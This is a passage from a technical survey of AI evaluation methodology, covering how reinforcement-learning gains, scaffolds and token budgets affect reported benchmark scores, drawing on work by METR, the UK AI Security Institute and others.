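The correction has limits. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 was still higher than the standard recipe's 59.9. Three of the Llama scores come from papers that used a different prompt template. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm how the ReLIFT and HPT teams had trained their baselines. A mixed-policy stage might still help a model that has first been properly fine-tuned, but none of the teams had reported that combination.

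### Extra attempts for one side

Some comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the starting model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this budget mismatch. They describe a recurring pattern in which a paper reports the trained model's chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) but allows the starting model only one attempt or five.

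Giving the trained model more attempts than the starting model can produce an apparent gain even when training has no effect. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving each problem per attempt, both before and after training. The starting model scores 30% with one attempt, while the trained model scores 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, with eight. A paper comparing these scores would report a gain of 64 points.

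Averaging over many attempts does not raise a model's expected score. Papers do not always make clear whether they report an average, or whether the score comes from a majority vote among the model's answers. Tu and colleagues re-tested several published models with the same family of prompts and the same marking program, and averaged the scores from 32 single attempts. Open-RS3, one of the models trained from the small DeepSeek model, scored 30.9% on AIME'24 in the re-test, compared with a published score of 46.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 29.7% for Open-RS3 and 28.7% for its starting model, so most of the gain disappeared.

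Some published scores were too low. A small Nemotron model from Nvidia scored 85.7% on AMC'23 in the re-test, against a published 79.3%. Tu and colleagues caution that these differences combine the effects of attempts, prompts and scoring rules, so they show how sensitive the scores are but don't isolate the effect of extra attempts. The researchers still regard reinforcement learning as effective on problems with checkable answers.

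### Adding an ability or making it easier to show

Even when a gain is measured correctly, training may have enabled the model to solve new problems, or it may have made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Giving both versions the same large number of attempts helps distinguish these. If the trained model does better with one attempt but the starting model catches up when both get many, training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

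DeepScaleR, the most convincing success in the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, fits that description on AIME'24. It led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt, but by only 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. By contrast, S1.1, a model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, led its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten, which suggests it had gained solutions that its starting model rarely or never found. The pattern is not fully consistent, since DeepScaleR kept more of its lead on the next year's problems, at 2.2 points with ten attempts.

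The random-reward result is a clearer case of training bringing out something already there, since random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a contributor to that paper, explains that the Qwen model often reasons by writing code, which it cannot run. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. This can happen because a quirk of the training algorithm tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

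Wu and colleagues think the model was mainly recalling answers. When shown the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did this on a newer benchmark. They then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement there, but correct rewards took the model beyond the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. A Llama model did not get that far even with correct rewards.

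Reinforcement learning can apparently do more than bring out abilities a model already has, depending on the model and its earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model improved results with both one attempt and 32, while applying it after supervised fine-tuning mainly made existing solutions more frequent. But failure in 16 or 32 attempts does not prove that the starting model lacked the ability.

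Most of these experiments used small open models and modest amounts of computing. Interconnects accepts that the gains in much of this small-scale work come partly from formatting, but expects reinforcement learning to teach new behavior when companies spend far more on it. It guesses that this later stage of training took 1–3% of the total computing for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for its successor, o3.

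## How much post-training and scaffolds added to released models

Either post-training or a scaffold can get a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. If the developer has already trained a model to do these things, an elaborate scaffold may add little. If not, a test with a plain scaffold may badly understate what the model can do. In March 2024, METR, a research organization that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, published an experiment that estimated the effect of each separately.

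### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR compared OpenAI's GPT-4 base model with the version OpenAI first released and with the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different base model, so that any gain could come only from post-training.

All three versions used a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python programs. METR then put the June version into three more elaborate scaffolds. The last added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked one.

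The 195 tasks ranged from building a small web server to answering hard science questions using the web. Each attempt could use 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

With the simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's better tools and reward model raised it to 38%, but this second gain was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% figures were each uncertain by 6 points either way, so luck in the choice of tasks could explain the difference. METR tentatively concluded that a scaffold can't easily transform a model that has already had competent post-training for this kind of work. Two open scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of a design called ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

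METR acknowledged that its own effort had been uneven. It spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so the 5% may be too low and the gain from post-training too large. For some groups of tasks, it had also checked beforehand that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. But METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than 8 points.

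The experiment also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. Replacing it with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold improved performance about as much as OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 had. But METR had developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then reused them on GPT-3.5, so equal work on both might have narrowed the gap between them. If the true gap was 20 points instead of 25, for example, the gain from GPT-4's post-training would be 1.25 times the gap instead of about equal to it.

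### Expressing a gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a more general unit for such gains. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a translation test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique needs compute C′ to reach that score, then:

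compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount. Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some made the model 100 times more expensive to run.

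Many of the estimates are lower bounds, because a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests was above 20. In translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even with a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

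Other estimates require a conversion. One technique improved a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers had previously trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Training on human marks for each step of the reasoning instead raised the score by 8 points. For comparison, a model with about 200 times more training compute scored 20 points higher with the old kind of verifier, 72% against 52%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain corresponds to:

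200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The better verifier was therefore worth about eight times more training compute. This estimate depends heavily on how much the extra compute raises the score. Had the larger model scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point gain would have been worth 200^(8/10), or about 69, times more compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high figure may mean only that further training does little to improve scores on that benchmark.

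The measure leaves out most agent scaffolds because a language model without one can't open a file or browse the web. No amount of extra training compute would let it match a model that can, so the ratio has no meaning. One exception was LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions. It put GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, a gain of more than 10 on this measure, but used about 80 times more compute per problem.

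The estimates also leave out human labor and the effect of combining techniques. Davidson and colleagues expect combined techniques to have diminishing returns, so multiplying the separate gains together would be wrong. The papers they drew on may also have used benchmarks that favored their own methods. The UK AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times is best read as the typical gain from a single technique on favorable tests.

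Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. By that estimate, post-training improved GPT-4's performance on METR's tasks very roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, the two models differed in more than compute, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had also received post-training.

### Claude Code and Codex against plain scaffolds

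By 2026, AI companies were selling their own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and tuning them for their models. METR still used two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its tests. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals so that the scaffold can carry out the best one.

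In February 2026, METR checked whether the companies' scaffolds would give better results. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, and compared each model's 50% time horizon across the two scaffolds. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% probability.

Because a different selection of tasks would have given somewhat different horizons, METR compared the scaffolds across many bootstrap samples. It made each sample by drawing tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it had as many as before, and then recalculated both horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, as one would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but by the usual standard the difference would be significant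 only if that share were below 2.5%.

METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A test this imprecise could miss a moderate advantage of one scaffold over another. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail on the same tasks, and the same is probably true of scaffolds. The suite has few tasks long enough to challenge newer models, and METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

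Quadrupling the token budget barely changed Opus 4.5's horizon in Claude Code. METR first gave the model 8 million tokens per task in both scaffolds, but its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by then, so the budget might have held the companies' scaffolds back. To check, METR repeated the Claude Code runs with 32 million tokens.

Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR did not explain the difference. It had first built Triframe for o1-preview, another OpenAI model, which might have made the design suit GPT-5, but it considered Triframe suited to reasoning models in general. METR's main comparison used the general scaffold that seemed to suit each model better, so it measured Claude Code and Codex against a stronger baseline than a single scaffold for both models would have provided.

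### The case that plain scaffolds undersell models

Critics of METR's measurements argue that programmers get more out of released models than METR does with its scaffolds. They say that much of the improvement users noticed during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that OpenAI now optimizes its models to work in Codex. If they are right, a chart of progress based on general scaffolds would understate what people can do with the models.

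METR's test does not rule this out, because it used the standard GPT-5 rather than OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex. The tester thought GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would matter, since it equals six to seven months of progress on METR's estimate of the long-run trend.

Both products also usually have a person checking the work, but METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. A person could have told either model to keep working. METR's result therefore applies to unsupervised work on self-contained tasks, and is weaker evidence about what a programmer and a model can do together.

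*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest numbers for the critics. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software work, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all used the standard scaffold.

They also tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the plainest scaffold to the fullest added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold shifted the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. But they had picked models that a leaderboard ranked close together, so the differences between them were bound to be small. The plainest scaffold was also deliberately bare and could not retry a failed tool call or shorten the growing record of its work. Moving from the middle scaffold, which could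 do both, to the fullest added 9 points for one model, 5 for another and 1.5 for the third.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) more closely matches METR's question. It tested newer models on 80 private programming tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

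The average for Opus 4.8 combined two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the split needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, an average of zero could hide large effects on particular kinds of work, and METR's averages might hide such effects too.

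### Large gaps on GAIA

Scaffolds have made more difference outside programming. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The 28-point gap Starace found for Claude Opus 4.7 came from GAIA's harder questions. For each of the five models, the table gives the percentage-point gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, leaving out attempts that a software defect spoiled.

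| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap of a few points. The figures for GPT-5.5 therefore show little or no effect, but the larger gaps for the Claude models are hard to explain by chance.

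The experiment used three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Sonnet and Opus did clearly better with either planning scaffold than with the ReAct loop. The ReAct loop had different tools, which could account for part of the difference.

Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to control costs. A scaffold that forces a planning step may have partly made up for the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on, but no one has run that comparison on these scaffolds.

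The results also run counter to what METR saw about which scaffolds suit which models. The planner, actor and rater design loosely resembles Triframe, yet it helped the Claude models most and made little difference to GPT-5.5. A scaffold's success with one generation of a company's models, on one kind of task, is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will work with the next generation or on another kind of task.

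### Supplied procedures on ARC-AGI-3

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used models with reasoning switched on. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score combines how many levels the player completes with how few actions they take relative to a reference count.

All four agents in the study ran on Codex. The general agent was told to keep working until it had finished. A variant was told to stop and report whenever it was unsure, and a script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without offering any advice. A third agent added a script that restarted the game after each loss, so the model no longer decided when to restart. The fourth, designed for ARC-AGI-3, also sorted the records by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked. No agent received extra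 rules or solutions.

The table gives each agent's average score in percent on 25 games, followed in brackets by its token use in millions, weighted roughly by price.

| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
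| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Changing one instruction raised the score in every row, and the specialized agent always scored highest. Each improvement also raised the cost, and Rodionov did not compare the agents at equal cost, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. A better agent may also cost more because it reaches later levels and keeps playing.

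With the specialized agent, GPT-5.5 scored 71.1% at its extra-high setting, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol with the general agent at that setting. GPT-5.5 used nearly four times as many tokens. Those two results alone would suggest no progress between the models, although GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 to 25 points ahead in every matched comparison at that setting.

The specialized agent's advantage fell from 26 points in the first row to 8 in the last, where the strongest configuration had little room left to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the agent's advantage rose from about 35% to about 79%. In these results, scaffolding matters less for stronger models if the gain is measured in points, but not if it is measured as a share of the possible improvement.

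On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to stop and report changed scores by between −1.5 and +2.3 points. Rodionov did not build a specialized agent for that benchmark, so one might still have helped.

### When scaffold effort still pays

Improving a scaffold helps most when the original one limits the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with a programming scaffold and 34% with a general one. A tester who started with the general scaffold could double the score by switching to the programming one, while a tester who started with the programming scaffold might find little left to gain. These different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement about how much scaffolds matter.

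Scaffolds also matter on tasks that require procedures the model has not learned to use reliably. The ARC-AGI-3 agents had all the information they needed to organize their own records and decide when to restart, yet they did better when a script or instruction made them do so. Developers have more opportunity to train these habits into a model for programming. METR notes that they can use any task a program can grade for reinforcement learning, and software tests grade code easily. This would explain why scaffolds make less difference in programming, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

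On ordinary programming tasks, once a model has a competent general scaffold, most further gains now seem to come from general training and post-training. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%. Across three scaffolds, Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and part of that spread may come from the difference between the two models. Companies' own published scores for Claude and Gemini were another 2 to 4 points higher, which the survey attributes to prompts, extra computing and choosing among several answers.

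When a model can already do a task, the choice of scaffold may affect running time and cost far more than the score. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, found that the choice among three scaffolds changed the quality of the results modestly but the running time substantially. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the same routine software job in several scaffolds. The model completed the job in all of them, but the most expensive scaffold cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. On a test with a fixed token budget, a difference of that size could determine whether the model finishes.

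## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

A token budget can end a test before the model has finished working. Testers set these budgets to save time and money, often without checking whether a larger budget would change the score. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets far above the usual ones. They also reviewed 61 published sources that reported results on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget.

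### The set-up

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro (both software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations marked against criteria that doctors wrote).

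The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. When the record of a run grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. The run ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

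Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, except in the cybersecurity tests, where every attempt had feedback. With feedback, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and the run stopped at the first correct one. Without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

### Reading a score at every budget

A long run also shows what a shorter budget would have produced. Let sᵢ be the final score of run i, which is 1 if any of its answers was right and 0 if none was. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there sᵢ is the best score the run achieved.) Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at budget t is then:

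Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The cumulative success curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)]

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. It finds the answer in three runs, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens. The success rate is therefore 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have reported 20% instead of 60%.

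To judge whether a curve was still rising when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A benchmark score that rises from 48% at 5 million tokens to 51% at 10 million has a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 / log₁₀ 2, or 3 / 0.301). In the institute's tests, the remaining growth counted as weak if the slope was below 1, so the last doubling had to add less than 0.3 points. This is a strict standard. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two more successes during the last doubling are enough to push the slope above 1, so a curve that counts as still rising may be rising very slowly.

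Using long runs to estimate performance at every smaller budget also assumes that a model works the same way whatever its budget. METR (2026) notes that an agent expecting to work for a week may plan differently from one expecting to work for a day. A model told to finish within 1 million tokens might therefore do better at that point than the curve suggests, and the gain from a larger budget would then be smaller. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

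### Large gains on some benchmarks, almost none on others

The table shows the average gain from the usual published budget to the largest one tested, combining runs with and without feedback. The figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
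|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains have spreads almost as large as the averages, so any one model may have gained much more or less than 12 points. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain. The test has only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

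Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the token budget also grew by less than 50%. Per tenfold increase in budget, they were rising about as fast as scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. By the slope test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. Scores on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench had much less room to improve with longer runs in this scaffold.

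AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, gives a much larger gain on the two software benchmarks, about 25%. The main reason is that it starts from 1 million tokens instead of 7.3 or 16 million. Published tests of these benchmarks usually limit time or the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens, using the most generous limit for the table. Terminal-Bench allows 3.3 hours for some tasks, which they converted to 7.3 million tokens, but the median limit is 15 minutes. For most Terminal-Bench tasks, the usual budget is therefore much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million.

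The 25% also appears to be a proportional increase. The same summary gives a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but the table shows gains of about 12 percentage points, so the 22% cannot be in percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. If that was 25% higher than their average at 1 million, they rose from about 53%, a gain of about 13 points.

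AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or attempting a break-in. This explanation fits the cybersecurity tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and HealthBench, where every model had levelled off within 16,000. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because the models had no tools but still improved with more tokens.

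### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens the model writes to solve those tasks.

They estimated how each of these changed with release date, allowing for the difficulty of the tasks. Converted into the difference between the oldest and newest model on tasks of average difficulty, the estimates are:

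| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so the efficiency figures could understate how many tokens these models save. The researchers checked this by repeating the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for this check.

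A small token budget hides more of what a newer model can do because the newer model can solve more of the hard tasks, which may need long runs. Extra tokens don't help with a task that a model has no way of solving. Suppose that half of 100 tasks take up to 1 million tokens and the other half take about 5 million. With enough tokens, an older model solves 40 of the short tasks and 5 of the long ones, while a newer model solves 45 and 30. The newer model leads by 5 tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens and by 30 with a budget of 10 million.

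Better efficiency has the opposite effect, because a more efficient model can succeed before a small budget runs out. If only efficiency had improved, tests with small budgets would show more progress than tests with large ones.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models clearly gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. On the other three benchmarks in the table, release date made little difference to how much they gained. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

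Newer models seem to have become better at using one long run in particular. McFadyen and colleagues compared giving the whole token budget to one run with splitting it across ten. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) makes a distinction that may help explain this. Some models gain from extra computing only up to the largest amount they used on any task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. Tillman regards the ability to keep improving as fairly recent and expects it to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. Testers can't assume that the score of a model with this ability will level off at the run lengths used in its training.

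### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared the tokens a task needs with the time it takes a skilled person. It used 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and took the cheapest successful run by any model on each. The tokens rose roughly as a power of human time:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

An eight-hour task therefore needs about 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the budget is only enough for the one-hour task, the model will fail the eight-hour one even if it could have finished with more tokens. The tester may then conclude that the model can't do long tasks.

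The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers earlier tests with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

Individual tasks vary a lot around this relationship, which is based only on tasks that some model has solved. Long tasks that no model has solved may need far more tokens than the formula predicts, or models may be unable to solve them at any budget.

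### How the budget changes the trend

AISI also measures cybersecurity progress by time horizon, but at an 80% probability of success instead of METR's 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The tests behind that estimate capped each task at only 2.5 million tokens. AISI knew this understated what the models could do, but kept the cap so that results from different years would be comparable and the best models would still fail some tasks.

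In July, AISI published estimates for a budget of 50 million tokens. The time horizon of frontier models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million tokens.

A larger budget would not make the trend steeper if it lengthened every model's horizon by the same factor. The whole line would just move up. It becomes steeper because newer models gain more. As an illustration, suppose that the best model of a year earlier had a horizon of 20 minutes with the small budget and 48 minutes with the large one:

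| Budget | A year earlier | Now | Growth | Doublings in 12 months | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 6× | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| 50 million tokens | 48 minutes | 14 hours | 17.5× | 4.1 | 2.9 months |

The second trend is about 60% steeper (4.1 / 2.6 ≈ 1.6). Both rates come from matched comparisons, so a forecaster who extends the trend also has to choose a token budget.

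The 14-hour estimate is rough because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so extra tokens could hardly improve either model's results on the longest tasks.

In May, AISI said that without the cap, success rates were so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate". The July estimates used a fitting method that penalizes extreme values. This method can give a finite estimate when the data alone would not, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. The steeper trend is based on these estimates, so its exact slope is uncertain too.

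Lyptus Research also found an increase when it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 to 10 million tokens. The model's cybersecurity horizon grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured the horizon at a 50% probability of success, so its hours aren't comparable with AISI's.

Larger token budgets don't improve results on every kind of task. A larger budget barely changed Opus 4.5's horizon in METR's Claude Code runs, and scores on SWE-bench Pro barely changed after 16 million tokens. METR's result covers only one model in one scaffold, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion about software, but forecasters shouldn't apply the 60% figure from cybersecurity to other kinds of work without testing it.

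### When nobody says whether the answer is right

In much real work, a model doesn't find out straight away whether its answer is correct. Without that feedback, the gain on FrontierMath was almost the same, at 11.4 points compared with 11.9, but the gain on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 15.5 points to 8.3.

Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. A model could get full credit even if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but a user would have to work out which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small trial suggested that another model could often pick out the right answer on some benchmarks.

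Feedback is more realistic in cybersecurity, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. Programmers can also run tests, and mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof. The lack of feedback in real use is therefore a stronger objection to the gain on Humanity's Last Exam than to AISI's cybersecurity horizons.

### How extra attempts can flatter a score

When a model can submit unlimited answers and is told whether each is right, it can succeed by guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, the model can try every number and be certain to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but the remaining runs still consisted largely of many short attempts. Allowing further answers after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Some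 of that difference probably comes from models using feedback to rule out wrong answers, which is less useful to someone who doesn't already know the right answer.

Scores also depend on how the token budget is divided among runs. Splitting the same total budget among ten runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6% and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. On the other three benchmarks, it added only 3 to 6 percentage points.

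Both large gains come from benchmarks where another language model marks the answers, so each extra attempt gives the marker another chance to accept a wrong answer. When the researchers checked a sample with two stronger models, they found that the original marker had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam. At that rate, ten attempts would inflate the score by at most about half a point, so marking errors can't explain the gain there.

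The evidence from HealthBench is weaker. On answers where the stronger models roughly agreed, the original marker gave a score more than 0.2 too high (on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1) 17% of the time, and more than 0.2 too low about as often. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true in a plain average. But a task counts as solved here if any one of the ten runs passes, so a score that is too high can create a success, while one that is too low often changes nothing. If the errors were independent, the probability that at least one of ten answers was marked more than 0.2 too high would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The actual figure is lower because the errors tend to occur on the same questions, but part of HealthBench's 28-point gain may still be marking noise.

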